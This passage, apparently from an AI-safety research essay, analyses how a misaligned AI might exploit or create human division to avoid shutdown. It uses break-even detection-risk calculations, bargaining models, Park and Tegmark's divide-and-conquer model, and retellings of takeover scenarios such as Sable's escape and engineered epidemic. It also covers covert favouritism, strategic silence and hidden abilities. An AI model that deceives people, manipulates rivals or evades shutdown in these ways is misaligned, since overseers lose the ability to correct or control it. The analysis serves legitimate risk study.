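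The online appendix to *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* includes formulas simple enough for a worked example. Suppose the groups could produce 100 if they spent all their time producing, and the ruler would collect nothing if they spent all their time resisting. The last column shows the case where the ruler instead lives off a natural resource worth 100, and the groups can only resist or fight each other.

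| Number of groups | Goods produced | Ruler's tax rate | Revenue from goods | Revenue from the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 67% | 33 | 50 |
| 4 | 25 | 80% | 20 | 75 |

With four groups, the ruler can tax goods at 80% without provoking any resistance. But the groups spend three-quarters of their labour fighting each other, so they produce little to tax. Revenue from the resource still rises with the number of groups, because infighting takes labour away from resistance without reducing the resource.

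A ruler with both kinds of income loses from division at first, but gains from further division once there are enough groups. For example, suppose the groups could produce at most four times what the resource is worth. With the same formulas, the ruler's revenue falls until there are five groups. It rises slowly after that, but never returns to its level with two groups.

A dependent AI is like the ruler who relies on his subjects' labour, because people make its chips and run its power stations. An AI with its own robots would be more like the ruler with oil. If the comparison holds, the AI would benefit more from human quarrels as its dependence ended, which again contradicts the claim that division matters most while the AI still depends on humans.

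The comparison changes if the AI is trying to seize power rather than live off people who already obey it. Kenkel's appendix also models an outsider trying to take over from several groups that each want to rule. The outsider is more likely to win when there are more groups, because each has a smaller chance of ruling afterwards and so less reason to help drive the outsider away. A misaligned AI could be in both positions, in which case it would want people to be able to work together on its data centres but not against it.

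In other models, rulers can gain from stirring up conflict. *Beyond divide and rule* describes weak rulers who let their country fall into civil war. The fighting reduces what they can tax but lets them put more resources into raising the tax rate, and the incentive is stronger where there is more natural wealth. In a model by Alder and Wang (2014), in *Divide and Rule*, elites deliberately start conflicts to interrupt trade between ethnic groups, because trade would teach the groups to trust each other. A ruler can therefore benefit from creating a division, depending on what the ruler lives off and how the division affects the groups' ability to resist.

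### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much risk of discovery an AI should accept. Suppose it has a 30% chance of getting what it wants if it waits. If it divides people instead, it has a 45% chance if nobody notices and a 5% chance if somebody does. Let *q* be the probability of detection. The chance that division succeeds is then

0.45(1 − *q*) + 0.05*q* = 0.45 − 0.40*q*.

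This is greater than 0.30, making division the better choice, only if the chance of detection, *q*, is below 37.5%. A campaign to divide people would take many steps, and the total risk of detection grows with each one. If each step carries an independent 5% risk, the total is 37% after nine steps and 40% after ten, so division is the worse choice if the campaign needs ten or more steps.

The three success rates are invented, and each could easily be different.

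| Chance of success | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting: 30% | People trust the AI with more work, or let it help design its successor | Better monitoring, a stronger rival AI, or a planned replacement with different goals |
| Undetected division: 45% | Stopping the AI takes many factions, and they already distrust each other | One faction has a veto, or conflict damages the AI's supplies |
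| Detected division: 5% | The AI has copies elsewhere, or hosts that would keep it anyway | Discovery leads to a quick joint shutdown |

The detection risk the AI can accept depends heavily on its chance of success from waiting. If that chance rises to 40%, division is the better choice only when the risk of detection is below 12.5%. If it falls to 20%, the limit rises to 62.5%. If the chance from waiting is unchanged but the AI could still succeed 20% of the time after being caught, the limit is 60%.

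The 30% already has to include the chance that people discover the AI's misalignment while it waits, as they do in both endings of *AI 2027*. The calculation also treats success as all or nothing, although an AI might be content with part of what it wants.

### Bargaining in the open

An AI could try to get that part by telling humans what it wants and offering them a deal. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone or set them against each other. But once it had revealed its goals, it could no longer wait unnoticed.

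The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of bargaining between states to conflict between AI and humans. Two sides that want the same resources can agree on how to divide them, or they can fight, which destroys some of the resources and gives the winner the rest. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of everything. From fighting, the AI can expect 24% of the original total (0.3 × 0.8) and humans can expect 56% (0.7 × 0.8). Any deal that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both sides than war.

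Goldstein writes about AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity. The model has little bearing on an AI that humans could switch off without a struggle, since they would have no reason to offer it anything. It becomes relevant when an AI still needs people but could make shutting it down difficult or damaging, and even then Goldstein thinks the two sides could easily fail to reach a deal.

The AI and humans might disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance, while humans think it has only 10%. The AI will want at least 40% of the resources, but humans expect to get 72% by fighting, so they will offer at most 28%. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought a war like this, and both sides have reasons to bluff. Many people might not believe that an AI could win. An AI that had spent years hiding its abilities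 would have made this problem worse.

It would also be hard for an AI to make a lasting promise. If humans expect it to become much stronger, they can expect it to demand better terms later, so they may prefer to fight while they are ahead. Slowing its growth could help, but the AI might refuse to give up the right to improve itself. It might also refuse to leave an off-switch in human hands, because that would weaken it in every later negotiation.

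Even if humans and an AI started fighting, both sides might prefer to limit the conflict. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. This is a stag hunt in which a side does better by holding back only if the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can rely on familiar limits, such as sparing each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return.

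The follow-up scenario illustrates how burdensome enforcement could be. After Agent-4, its Chinese ally and the American AI make their deal, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute for a few months and watch for hidden data centres and biological weapons. Data centres then come back online gradually, as inspectors get devices that verify what the machines are doing and factories start producing chips that can run only the AI that enforces the treaty. The humans also trust that AI, though many of their leaders are mistaken to do so.

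Goldstein suggests ways to make peace more attractive, including better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and property and contract rights so that AIs can trade with people. If these worked, an AI would have less to gain from either a treacherous turn or a campaign of division. Goldstein also suggests keeping AIs divided by giving them different designs and strong ties to particular countries, so that they would find it harder to unite against humans.

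### Quiet division, and AIs that cannot wait

Many of the harms of division come from open conflict, and an AI might avoid them by quietly using existing disagreements. It could work for everyone at a company while putting slightly more effort into requests from people who want to keep it running. Agent-5 does something similar when its advice plays down arguments for decisions that would hurt it, and when it tells officials which senators might be useful allies. Quiet influence of this kind puts no chip factories at risk, and investigators would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary advice.

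Favouritism can weaken opposition without a war. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2020), in *A Theory of Political Favoritism and Internal Conflicts*, model a government that ranks social groups and taxes the stronger ones less, which makes it harder for them all to resist together. But they find that the ranking also gives groups something to fight over. In Kenkel's appendix, a ruler who lives off the labour of two groups doesn't even raise more revenue by taxing one more heavily than the other, because the disadvantaged group works less and fights harder for a share of the goods, and the other group then works less too.

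An AI might escape this problem if the disadvantaged group never noticed, but quiet methods may achieve less. If they raised the chance of success only from 30% to 35%, the AI could accept a detection risk of no more than about 17%. Quiet methods would need to be much harder to detect than an open campaign.

An AI can also be useful to people while exploiting their divisions. If it does excellent work for two rival governments, each may keep using it for fear of falling behind the other. The AI would then have a reason to keep the rivalry going, and could do so by accurately reporting to each side what the other was building.

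Waiting makes much less sense for an AI that expects to be replaced by one with different goals. Suppose that, in the break-even example, waiting gives it only a 5% chance of success, the same chance it has if caught. It then loses nothing by being detected, so dividing people is the better choice however likely they are to notice. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally are close to this position in the follow-up scenario, which is why they push for conflict despite poor odds.

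An AI that expects to be replaced isn't always under pressure to act. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 knows that Agent-5 will succeed it and is content to wait, because it is designing Agent-5. The pressure comes when people take that work away or give it to another system. An AI in that position might also try to bargain, and it could run out of time before a campaign to divide people had any effect.

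## The case that human rivalry would help the AI without any strategy on its part

A campaign to divide people takes time and might be discovered, so an AI would have little reason to run one if people were already too divided to agree on a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown needs all ten factions to join, as in the earlier example, but rivalry has already cut each one's probability of joining to 50%. The shutdown would then work about once in a thousand attempts. Making the factions more suspicious of each other would gain the AI almost nothing, and its risk of getting caught would be as high as before.

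On this view, the AI doesn't need to be patient or politically skilled, because people have their own reasons not to stop a system they suspect.

### Why nobody wants to stop first

A company that withdraws a suspect AI loses customers to its competitors, and a government that does so may fall behind its rivals. If the rivals keep running their own systems, much of the danger remains.

Suppose two countries each run a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would hit both. The total risk is 19%. If one country stops, it falls behind and the risk drops only 9 percentage points, to 10%. Stopping alone makes sense only if that country thinks the catastrophe would be at least 11 times as bad as falling behind. If both stop, they remove all 19 points and neither falls behind the other.

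A country that stops alone achieves even less if its rival runs the same system, as happens in the AI Futures Project's scenario after China steals a copy of Agent-4. If one copy is dangerous, the other is too, so switching off only one may barely reduce the risk.

A race also makes it harder to find out whether a system is safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race leaves less time and money for safety research, encourages secrecy and discourages the two sides from working together. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. In *AI 2027*, the committee that narrowly votes to keep using Agent-4 faces this choice.

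Companies put similar pressure on each other. AI executives often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, but Thorbecke (2026) suggests in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the fiercest pressure comes from their competitors at home. Opponents of regulation have also used China as an argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". An AI that wanted to avoid being tested would have benefited from this campaign without doing anything.

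Governments sometimes act alone to stop a system, as the US did with Fable and Mythos. But the US still had comparable models from OpenAI, so it gave up little by acting. It would be harder for a government to stop a suspect system if it had no domestic substitute and a foreign rival was close behind.

### The United States and China in 2026

People disagree about how close behind China is and whether it is racing at all. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, but they think it might start if it came to believe the American story of a race. A mistaken belief would then have created a real rivalry, again with no help from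 an AI.

Many Americans who favour slowing down want a bigger lead first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological, since the fear of losing has persisted even though evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year.

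ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US could slow down alone and probably stay ahead. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American progress. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies released new models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This weakens the excuse that slowing down means losing, though this argument applies better to a planned slowdown than to an emergency shutdown of a country's best system.

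The two governments are also talking officially about AI safety again, after a two-year break that followed their meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations at that meeting, where the US sent mainly technical experts and China's group included political and foreign policy officials. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in a long-running unofficial dialogue said the dialogue rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

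Misbehaving AI agents helped give the new talks a subject. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. By September, such incidents were on the agenda for Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The US proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that this fitted badly with Trump's public position. Two days before the talks became public, Trump had told the United Nations that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

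The September summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

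The trade conflict continued throughout. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Such disputes also affect discussions of AI safety. Thorbecke reported that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

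These events give the rivalry view only partial support. The two governments don't seem close to an agreement that would make a joint shutdown easy. But dangerous behaviour by AI led them to hold talks, so an AI that relied on their rivalry would have to avoid alarming both at once.

An accident could also push the United States and China apart. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government could reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack by its rival. An AI could cause such a crisis while pursuing a goal unrelated to human politics.

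### Why threatened people may fail to unite

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models mathematically how people facing a common threat can fail to unite. In the model, a "pro-human movement" wants to stop AI from replacing people, and an "AI replacement movement" wants to deploy AI without such limits. The pro-human movement's opponent is therefore a group of humans, mainly the companies and investors driving automation, not a scheming AI.

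The pro-human movement has *m* parts and its opponent has *n*. They fight a series of battles along a line, and each battle moves the front by one place. The movement wins the conflict if it gets *n* battles ahead and loses if it falls *m* battles behind. Each side's total strength is fixed, so splitting into more parts makes each part weaker. If the opponent's total strength is *s* times the movement's, the movement wins any given battle with probability

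*p* = 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*).

Writing *x* for *sm*/*n*, its chance of winning the whole conflict is (1 − *x*^*m*)/(1 − *x*^(*m*+*n*)), or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *x* is exactly 1. With an opponent in ten parts, the formula gives these results:

| Parts in the movement | Chance of winning against an equally strong opponent | Chance of winning against an opponent four times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
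| 2 | 96% | 39% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% |
| 4 | 97% | under 1% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever the opponent is strong enough. A little division helps against an equal opponent because a movement with more parts can survive more defeats, but against a much stronger opponent the parts are too weak for this to matter.

Even then, the members may not choose it. Each has to pay a cost *c* up front for greater unity, and any member can veto the change. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit *b* in every later period, which it discounts at a rate *r*. A member supports unity only if its total future benefit, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is greater than the cost:

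(*b*/(e^*r* − 1)) × (increase in the chance of winning) > *c*.

In the table, merging two parts into one against the stronger opponent raises the chance of winning by about 21 percentage points. A member will therefore agree to merge only if it values victory at least 4.7 times as much as what it gives up by merging. If the yearly benefit equals that one-off loss, the member must value a payoff next year at least 82% as much as the same payoff now.

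Five weaknesses can lead a member to refuse. For each one, Park and Tegmark cite public statements by people in the AI industry that would encourage that weakness if listeners took them at face value.

| Weakness | Why the member refuses | A matching statement |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | It cares too little about the future | Mark Zuckerberg: companies must deal with familiar harms whether or not an existential crisis comes later |
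| Naivety | It underestimates what it would lose | Yann LeCun: AI will be like a very smart staff member who doesn't dominate |
| Collaboration | It expects to gain if the other side wins | Rich Sutton: people should embrace being succeeded by AI |
| Defeatism | It thinks the opponent will win anyway | Rich Sutton: succession to AI is inevitable |
| Complacency | It thinks the opponent is too weak to worry about | Andrew Ng: worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars |

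Defeatism and complacency come from misjudging *s* in opposite directions. A member who believes that the ten-part opponent is 20 times as strong as the movement thinks unity would raise the chance of winning from almost nothing to 0.05%, so pursuing it seems pointless. A member who believes that the opponent is only half as strong as the movement expects to win 99% of the time if the movement is split in two and 95% if it is united, so unity seems harmful.

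Park and Tegmark caution that the statements don't prove that anyone meant to divide the public. Some of the speakers presumably believed what they said. In the model, the opponent does nothing to create the five weaknesses. The members fail to unite because of their own costs and beliefs, so the model fits the rivalry view well. The model doesn't include a misaligned AI, but such an AI could benefit from the same failure.

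Letting any member veto unity often makes failure more likely than it would be in practice, because willing members could go ahead without the others. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 146 days in 2023 and won significant protections against AI, which helped the actors win theirs. The studios opposed them in that dispute, although Justine Bateman, a member of both the writers' and actors' unions, predicted that AI video companies would soon take the studios' business too.

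### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describing how people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever sought power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators can't ignore the public completely.

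People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply because the institutions need them. If AI took over most of the work, people would lose much of this second kind of influence, and their voting and buying would have less effect too. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. It would resemble Kenkel's ruler with oil, whose income doesn't depend on his subjects' work.

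Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. As AI companies grow richer, they can spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to protect human jobs. The losses may not be obvious at first. In one simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

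There is some evidence against this. Workers' share of the US economy has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through many waves of new technology. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with them at almost any mental work. That is plausible, but it is a prediction without a date.

If the gradual disempowerment argument is right, a misaligned AI could gain power mostly by waiting while people compete, because the process that makes people less necessary also removes their power to refuse. This would help much less if people suspected the AI today, because they still run the power stations and chip factories, and gradual disempowerment is too slow to prevent an immediate shutdown. Until the process is well advanced, the AI would have to rely on people's reluctance to act together.

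### What changes if there are many AIs

The argument so far is about a single AI facing divided humans. In practice there will be many AI systems, built by different companies and working for different people, and they may be as divided as humans are.

The researcher Matthew Barnett expects future conflicts to have AIs and people on both sides, rather than AIs against humans. On this view, an AI can be misaligned with some people and not with others. An AI that served North Korea faithfully would look misaligned to Americans, but the underlying disagreement would be between the two countries. Barnett also thinks that wars mostly start when the institutions that keep the peace break down, and that agents with very different goals can live together under shared laws.

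This seriously challenges the idea that a united humanity would cut off a misaligned AI. If human groups each rely on their own AIs, they may not even agree on which system is the problem. But mixed alliances don't make misalignment harmless. An AI that escaped from an American company and worked for North Korea would still be misaligned in the sense used here, because its developers never intended it to do that. It might also be deceiving its new hosts. If Barnett is right, such an AI would find hosts more easily, because each group would already want a powerful AI ally.

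Other writers think AIs from different developers could still work together against people. The AIs might all be misaligned and prefer to divide the world among themselves, much as the American and Chinese AIs do in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

One reply is that an AI could instead side with humans and expose the others. Humans have some advantages in offering it a deal, because they can negotiate openly and use courts and contracts, while AIs plotting to break the law would have to trust each other's promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win for much the same reason. The reward might not have to be huge if the AI cared much more about getting a modest amount of resources than about getting more beyond that.

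Suppose ten misaligned AIs each have an independent 5% chance of informing on the others. The chance that at least one will is then about 40%. But systems trained in similar ways might well make the same decision, and copies of one system almost certainly would. If all ten would make the same decision, the chance that any of them informs is only 5%.

An informer is also useful only if people can tell whether it is right. They could check a claim that another AI had tried to copy itself to an outside computer, but they might be unable to judge a highly technical argument about which of two AIs was secretly misaligned, especially if each accused the other. People might also fail to make a good offer in time, even if one was available.

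So people have the best chance of dividing the AIs early, while the AIs still need things that people can give or withhold and people can still check the AIs' claims. Later, the AIs may understand each other better than people understand any of them, and people may have little left to offer. Giving AIs different designs, as Goldstein suggests, would help, and so would limiting how freely they can communicate.

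Park and Tegmark's formula gives a rough idea of how much human division could help the AI. A united movement has a 20% chance of beating a united opponent four times as strong, and a 60% chance if the opponent is split into ten parts. Splitting the opponent into only two parts lowers the chance to 14%, because the movement then has to get two battles ahead and each half is still twice as strong as the movement. At least in this model, one informer might not be enough.

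### How this view differs from deliberate strategy

Humans could be disunited because of rivalry alone or because an AI is dividing them, so disunity by itself can't show that an AI is behind it. The two explanations differ in how much people would quarrel if the AI had no goals of its own. If rivalry is enough, they would quarrel about as much as they do now, whereas if the AI is dividing them, some quarrels would be milder or would never have started.

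The US imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so no recent AI started that dispute. A later AI could still have made it worse.

The best time to look for signs of a strategic AI is when people are close to agreeing. An AI gains little by dividing factions that would never have acted together, but it could gain a lot by stopping a shutdown that was about to succeed. Under ordinary rivalry, an alarming incident can lead enemies to negotiate, as it did in September 2026. If an AI were dividing people strategically, new disputes should tend to appear just when such talks threatened it, and investigators should be able to trace some of those disputes to its messages or advice.

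Silence would be much harder to trace. Suppose an AI's agents break into a Chinese power company by accident, Beijing blames Washington, and the AI could clear up the misunderstanding but says nothing. The AI is practising divide-and-rule if it keeps quiet because the quarrel protects it, even though it didn't mean to start the quarrel, but it is only lucky if nobody asked and it had no reason to speak up. Outside observers would see the same thing in both cases, so they couldn't tell them apart without knowing why the AI stayed silent.

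## How long dependence would last, and which route to power suits each stage

Rivalry and deliberate division both take time to work. If an AI needed people for only a few weeks, it could become impossible to shut down before governments had even begun to discuss doing so, and their distrust of each other would hardly matter.

### A fast way past human hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, come closest to this view. They think an AI far more intelligent than people would find a way to do without humans, even if nobody can predict how. They compare this to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where you can be sure of losing even though you can't predict its moves.

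Yudkowsky described one possible route in a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless. He argued that an AI with internet access would probably start by getting people to do things for it, since many would be glad to help. But people are "glacially slow", so it would want fast, reliable infrastructure of its own. Its helpers would carry out the steps needed to build nanofactories, hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule. Once it had these, it would no longer need the helpers, and it wouldn't have to tell anyone so.

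The book illustrates the argument with a story about Sable, an AI trained by a company named Galvanic. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the story chapter by chapter. Sable steals a copy of itself and acquires 2,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI. For two months its copies befriend lonely people, run scams and work remotely as paid freelancers, using computer-generated faces. A human go-between installs robots for it in an isolated barn. Three months later, its main worry is that someone else will build a competing AI, so it corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals and sets researchers and their employers against each other.

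Sable still can't reach some military labs, so it looks for a way to weaken human control without losing the infrastructure it needs. It arranges an epidemic of a disease that only AI can treat, which lets it choose whom to save. Soon every GPU in the world is running a version of Sable to design cures. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and labour shortages have ended all resistance to automation. Sable doesn't understand its own workings well enough to improve itself until three years after leaving the lab. It quickly becomes superintelligent after that and develops nanotechnology in about a week.

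So even Sable depends on people for about three years. Divide-and-rule plays only a small part in that time. Sable uses it against competing AI projects, not against people who want to shut it down, because nobody knows there is anything to shut down. It gains far more by making people need it. In Emerson's terms, the epidemic raises humanity's dependence on Sable while Sable still depends on the people who run the power stations.

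Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made Sable's expansion slow. They write on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, that Sable could plausibly have gone straight to superintelligence if Galvanic had told it to improve itself as much as possible. They add that technology sometimes advances in jumps, and that most of the world first heard of the atomic bomb after one had fallen on Japan. The bomb is a better example of secrecy than of speed, though, since a huge workforce had spent years building it.

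They also allow for a much slower path in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where AI spreads gradually through the economy until, on an ordinary Tuesday, AIs acting together could cut humanity "out of the loop". They are confident about how the story ends but uncertain about when, so their argument supports the claim that dependence could be very short, but not that it will be. The scenario in which dependence is very short relies heavily on the week of nanotechnology research. In the story, the experiments go quickly because the parts move tiny distances and many tests run at once, but a real AI would first need equipment that could run such tests, and people would probably have to build it.

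### How much time division could buy

A short period of dependence could still be dangerous for an AI that people already suspected. Suppose these people have a 1% chance each day of agreeing on a joint shutdown, and the AI can halve this chance by setting them against each other.

| Time until the AI no longer needs people | Chance it survives without division | Chance it survives with division | Gain from division |
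|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 100 days | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| 1 year | 3% | 16% | 13 points |
| 3 years | almost 0 | 0.4% | under 1 point |

Division helps most when the AI needs a few more months. If it needs only ten days, people will probably be too slow to shut it down anyway, and over three years they will almost certainly shut it down despite their quarrels. The 1% daily chance of shutdown is invented, and a real chance would jump after an alarming incident. But for any steady daily chance, halving it helps the AI most when the AI would otherwise have about a one-in-four chance of surviving for as long as it needs.

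The problem lasts from when people start to suspect the AI until it no longer needs them, which can be much shorter than the whole period of dependence. Sable needs people for three years but never faces the problem, because nobody suspects it. An AI caught early might have to depend on people who suspect it for a decade.

### Cotra and Lee on robots, repair and know-how

In 2026 Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated how long AI will depend on humans. Their estimates in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* differ by decades. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never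 happens.

Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University, where Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, human supervision and thin profit margins. Waymo's driverless taxis work, but he thinks the company will still need years to replace most human drivers. For humanoid robots, he expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype that can do what a person does and the hundred million or more cheap, repairable machines that would be needed.

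Cotra expects the AI industry to move faster than that, because it faces little regulation and its companies are already trying to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would add more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary abilities.

They also disagree about why today's humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which should improve along with the rest of AI. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the right training data. Robots might compensate with other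 sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to detect what their cameras miss. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

Repair may be a bigger obstacle than dexterity. A human body heals and can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory and will never pay for itself. Lee says companies usually do better with a simpler machine that handles 90% of a task and a person who carries the parts to it. He expects this arrangement to last, with machines doing up to 99% of the work and people doing the rest.

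Unwritten knowledge could also prolong dependence. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating it would be profitable, since chip factories have probably automated most of their routine tasks already. Cotra answers that TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips, so anything that helped build more factories would be worth a great deal.

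Cotra's replies are reasonable, but they assume that people will have done most of the automation before a misaligned AI needs it. If they haven't, the AI would have to learn these skills while its suppliers were watching.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra and Lee agree more about an earlier milestone, when an AI might know how to do every job and need people only for physical work. Untrained workers could wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots replace people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

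Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee estimates tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't finish are spread all over the world. Someone has to climb the telephone pole and crawl through the duct, and if the AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there. Both accept, as a guess, that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole industry, count how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs, and track the number still needed as it falls.

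The usefulness of divide-and-rule to an AI depends heavily on how many people it needs. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could be enough. One friendly government could supply them, and the AI would have little reason to divide anyone else except to protect that government. If it needs tens of millions of people in particular places, it has to keep many countries cooperating at once.

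The AI's position may change more when it stops needing human expertise than when it stops needing physical labor. An AI that relies on TSMC's engineers can't easily replace them, so their employer and their government each have something close to a veto. It could more easily replace untrained workers guided through earpieces. If it needs the workers of any two countries out of ten, then under the earlier bargaining formula it gets 82 out of 100 when the countries bargain separately and 50 when they bargain as one.

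How long this arrangement would last is uncertain. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI will probably surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thinks such AIs could direct human labour to build robots and no longer need that labour within a year or two. Kokotajlo expects a faster transition. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described superintelligent AIs converting car factories to make robots, as governments convert factories in wartime, and creating a robot economy in months. The essay *The Industrial Explosion* places AI-directed human labour before fully automatic factories because it requires better AI but not better robots. The pace of that first stage would depend partly on regulation and on how readily people adapted.

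If people are slow to adapt, an AI could depend on their physical labor for years. It would then have a strong interest in which countries cooperated, and whether they did so out of fear of each other.

### Barely managing alone, and doing better alone

Self-sufficiency wouldn't remove every reason to keep people around. Cotra has since proposed three thresholds for any industry, in a later issue of Planned Obsolescence:

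- **Adequacy:** machines can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed things up.

Farming hasn't even reached adequacy. Tractors make farmers far more productive, but if every farmer stopped work, the tractors would stand still. Chess has passed supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a chess computer down.

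Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thinks research adequacy is very close and may already have been reached unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could only just manage it. She expects parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as AIs learned physical skills and companies built enough machines for them to operate.

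A self-sufficient AI has at least reached production adequacy, but its output could still collapse without people. It would survive a worldwide strike but might take years to recover, and people could attack it during that time. A rational AI at this point would much rather keep its workers. Cotra thinks that by the time it reached production supremacy, every country would rely on automated armed forces and AIs could easily take over. An AI that people had found out about could be in the most danger between these thresholds, because people could still defeat it even though it no longer needed them.

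### Would killing everyone be suicide?

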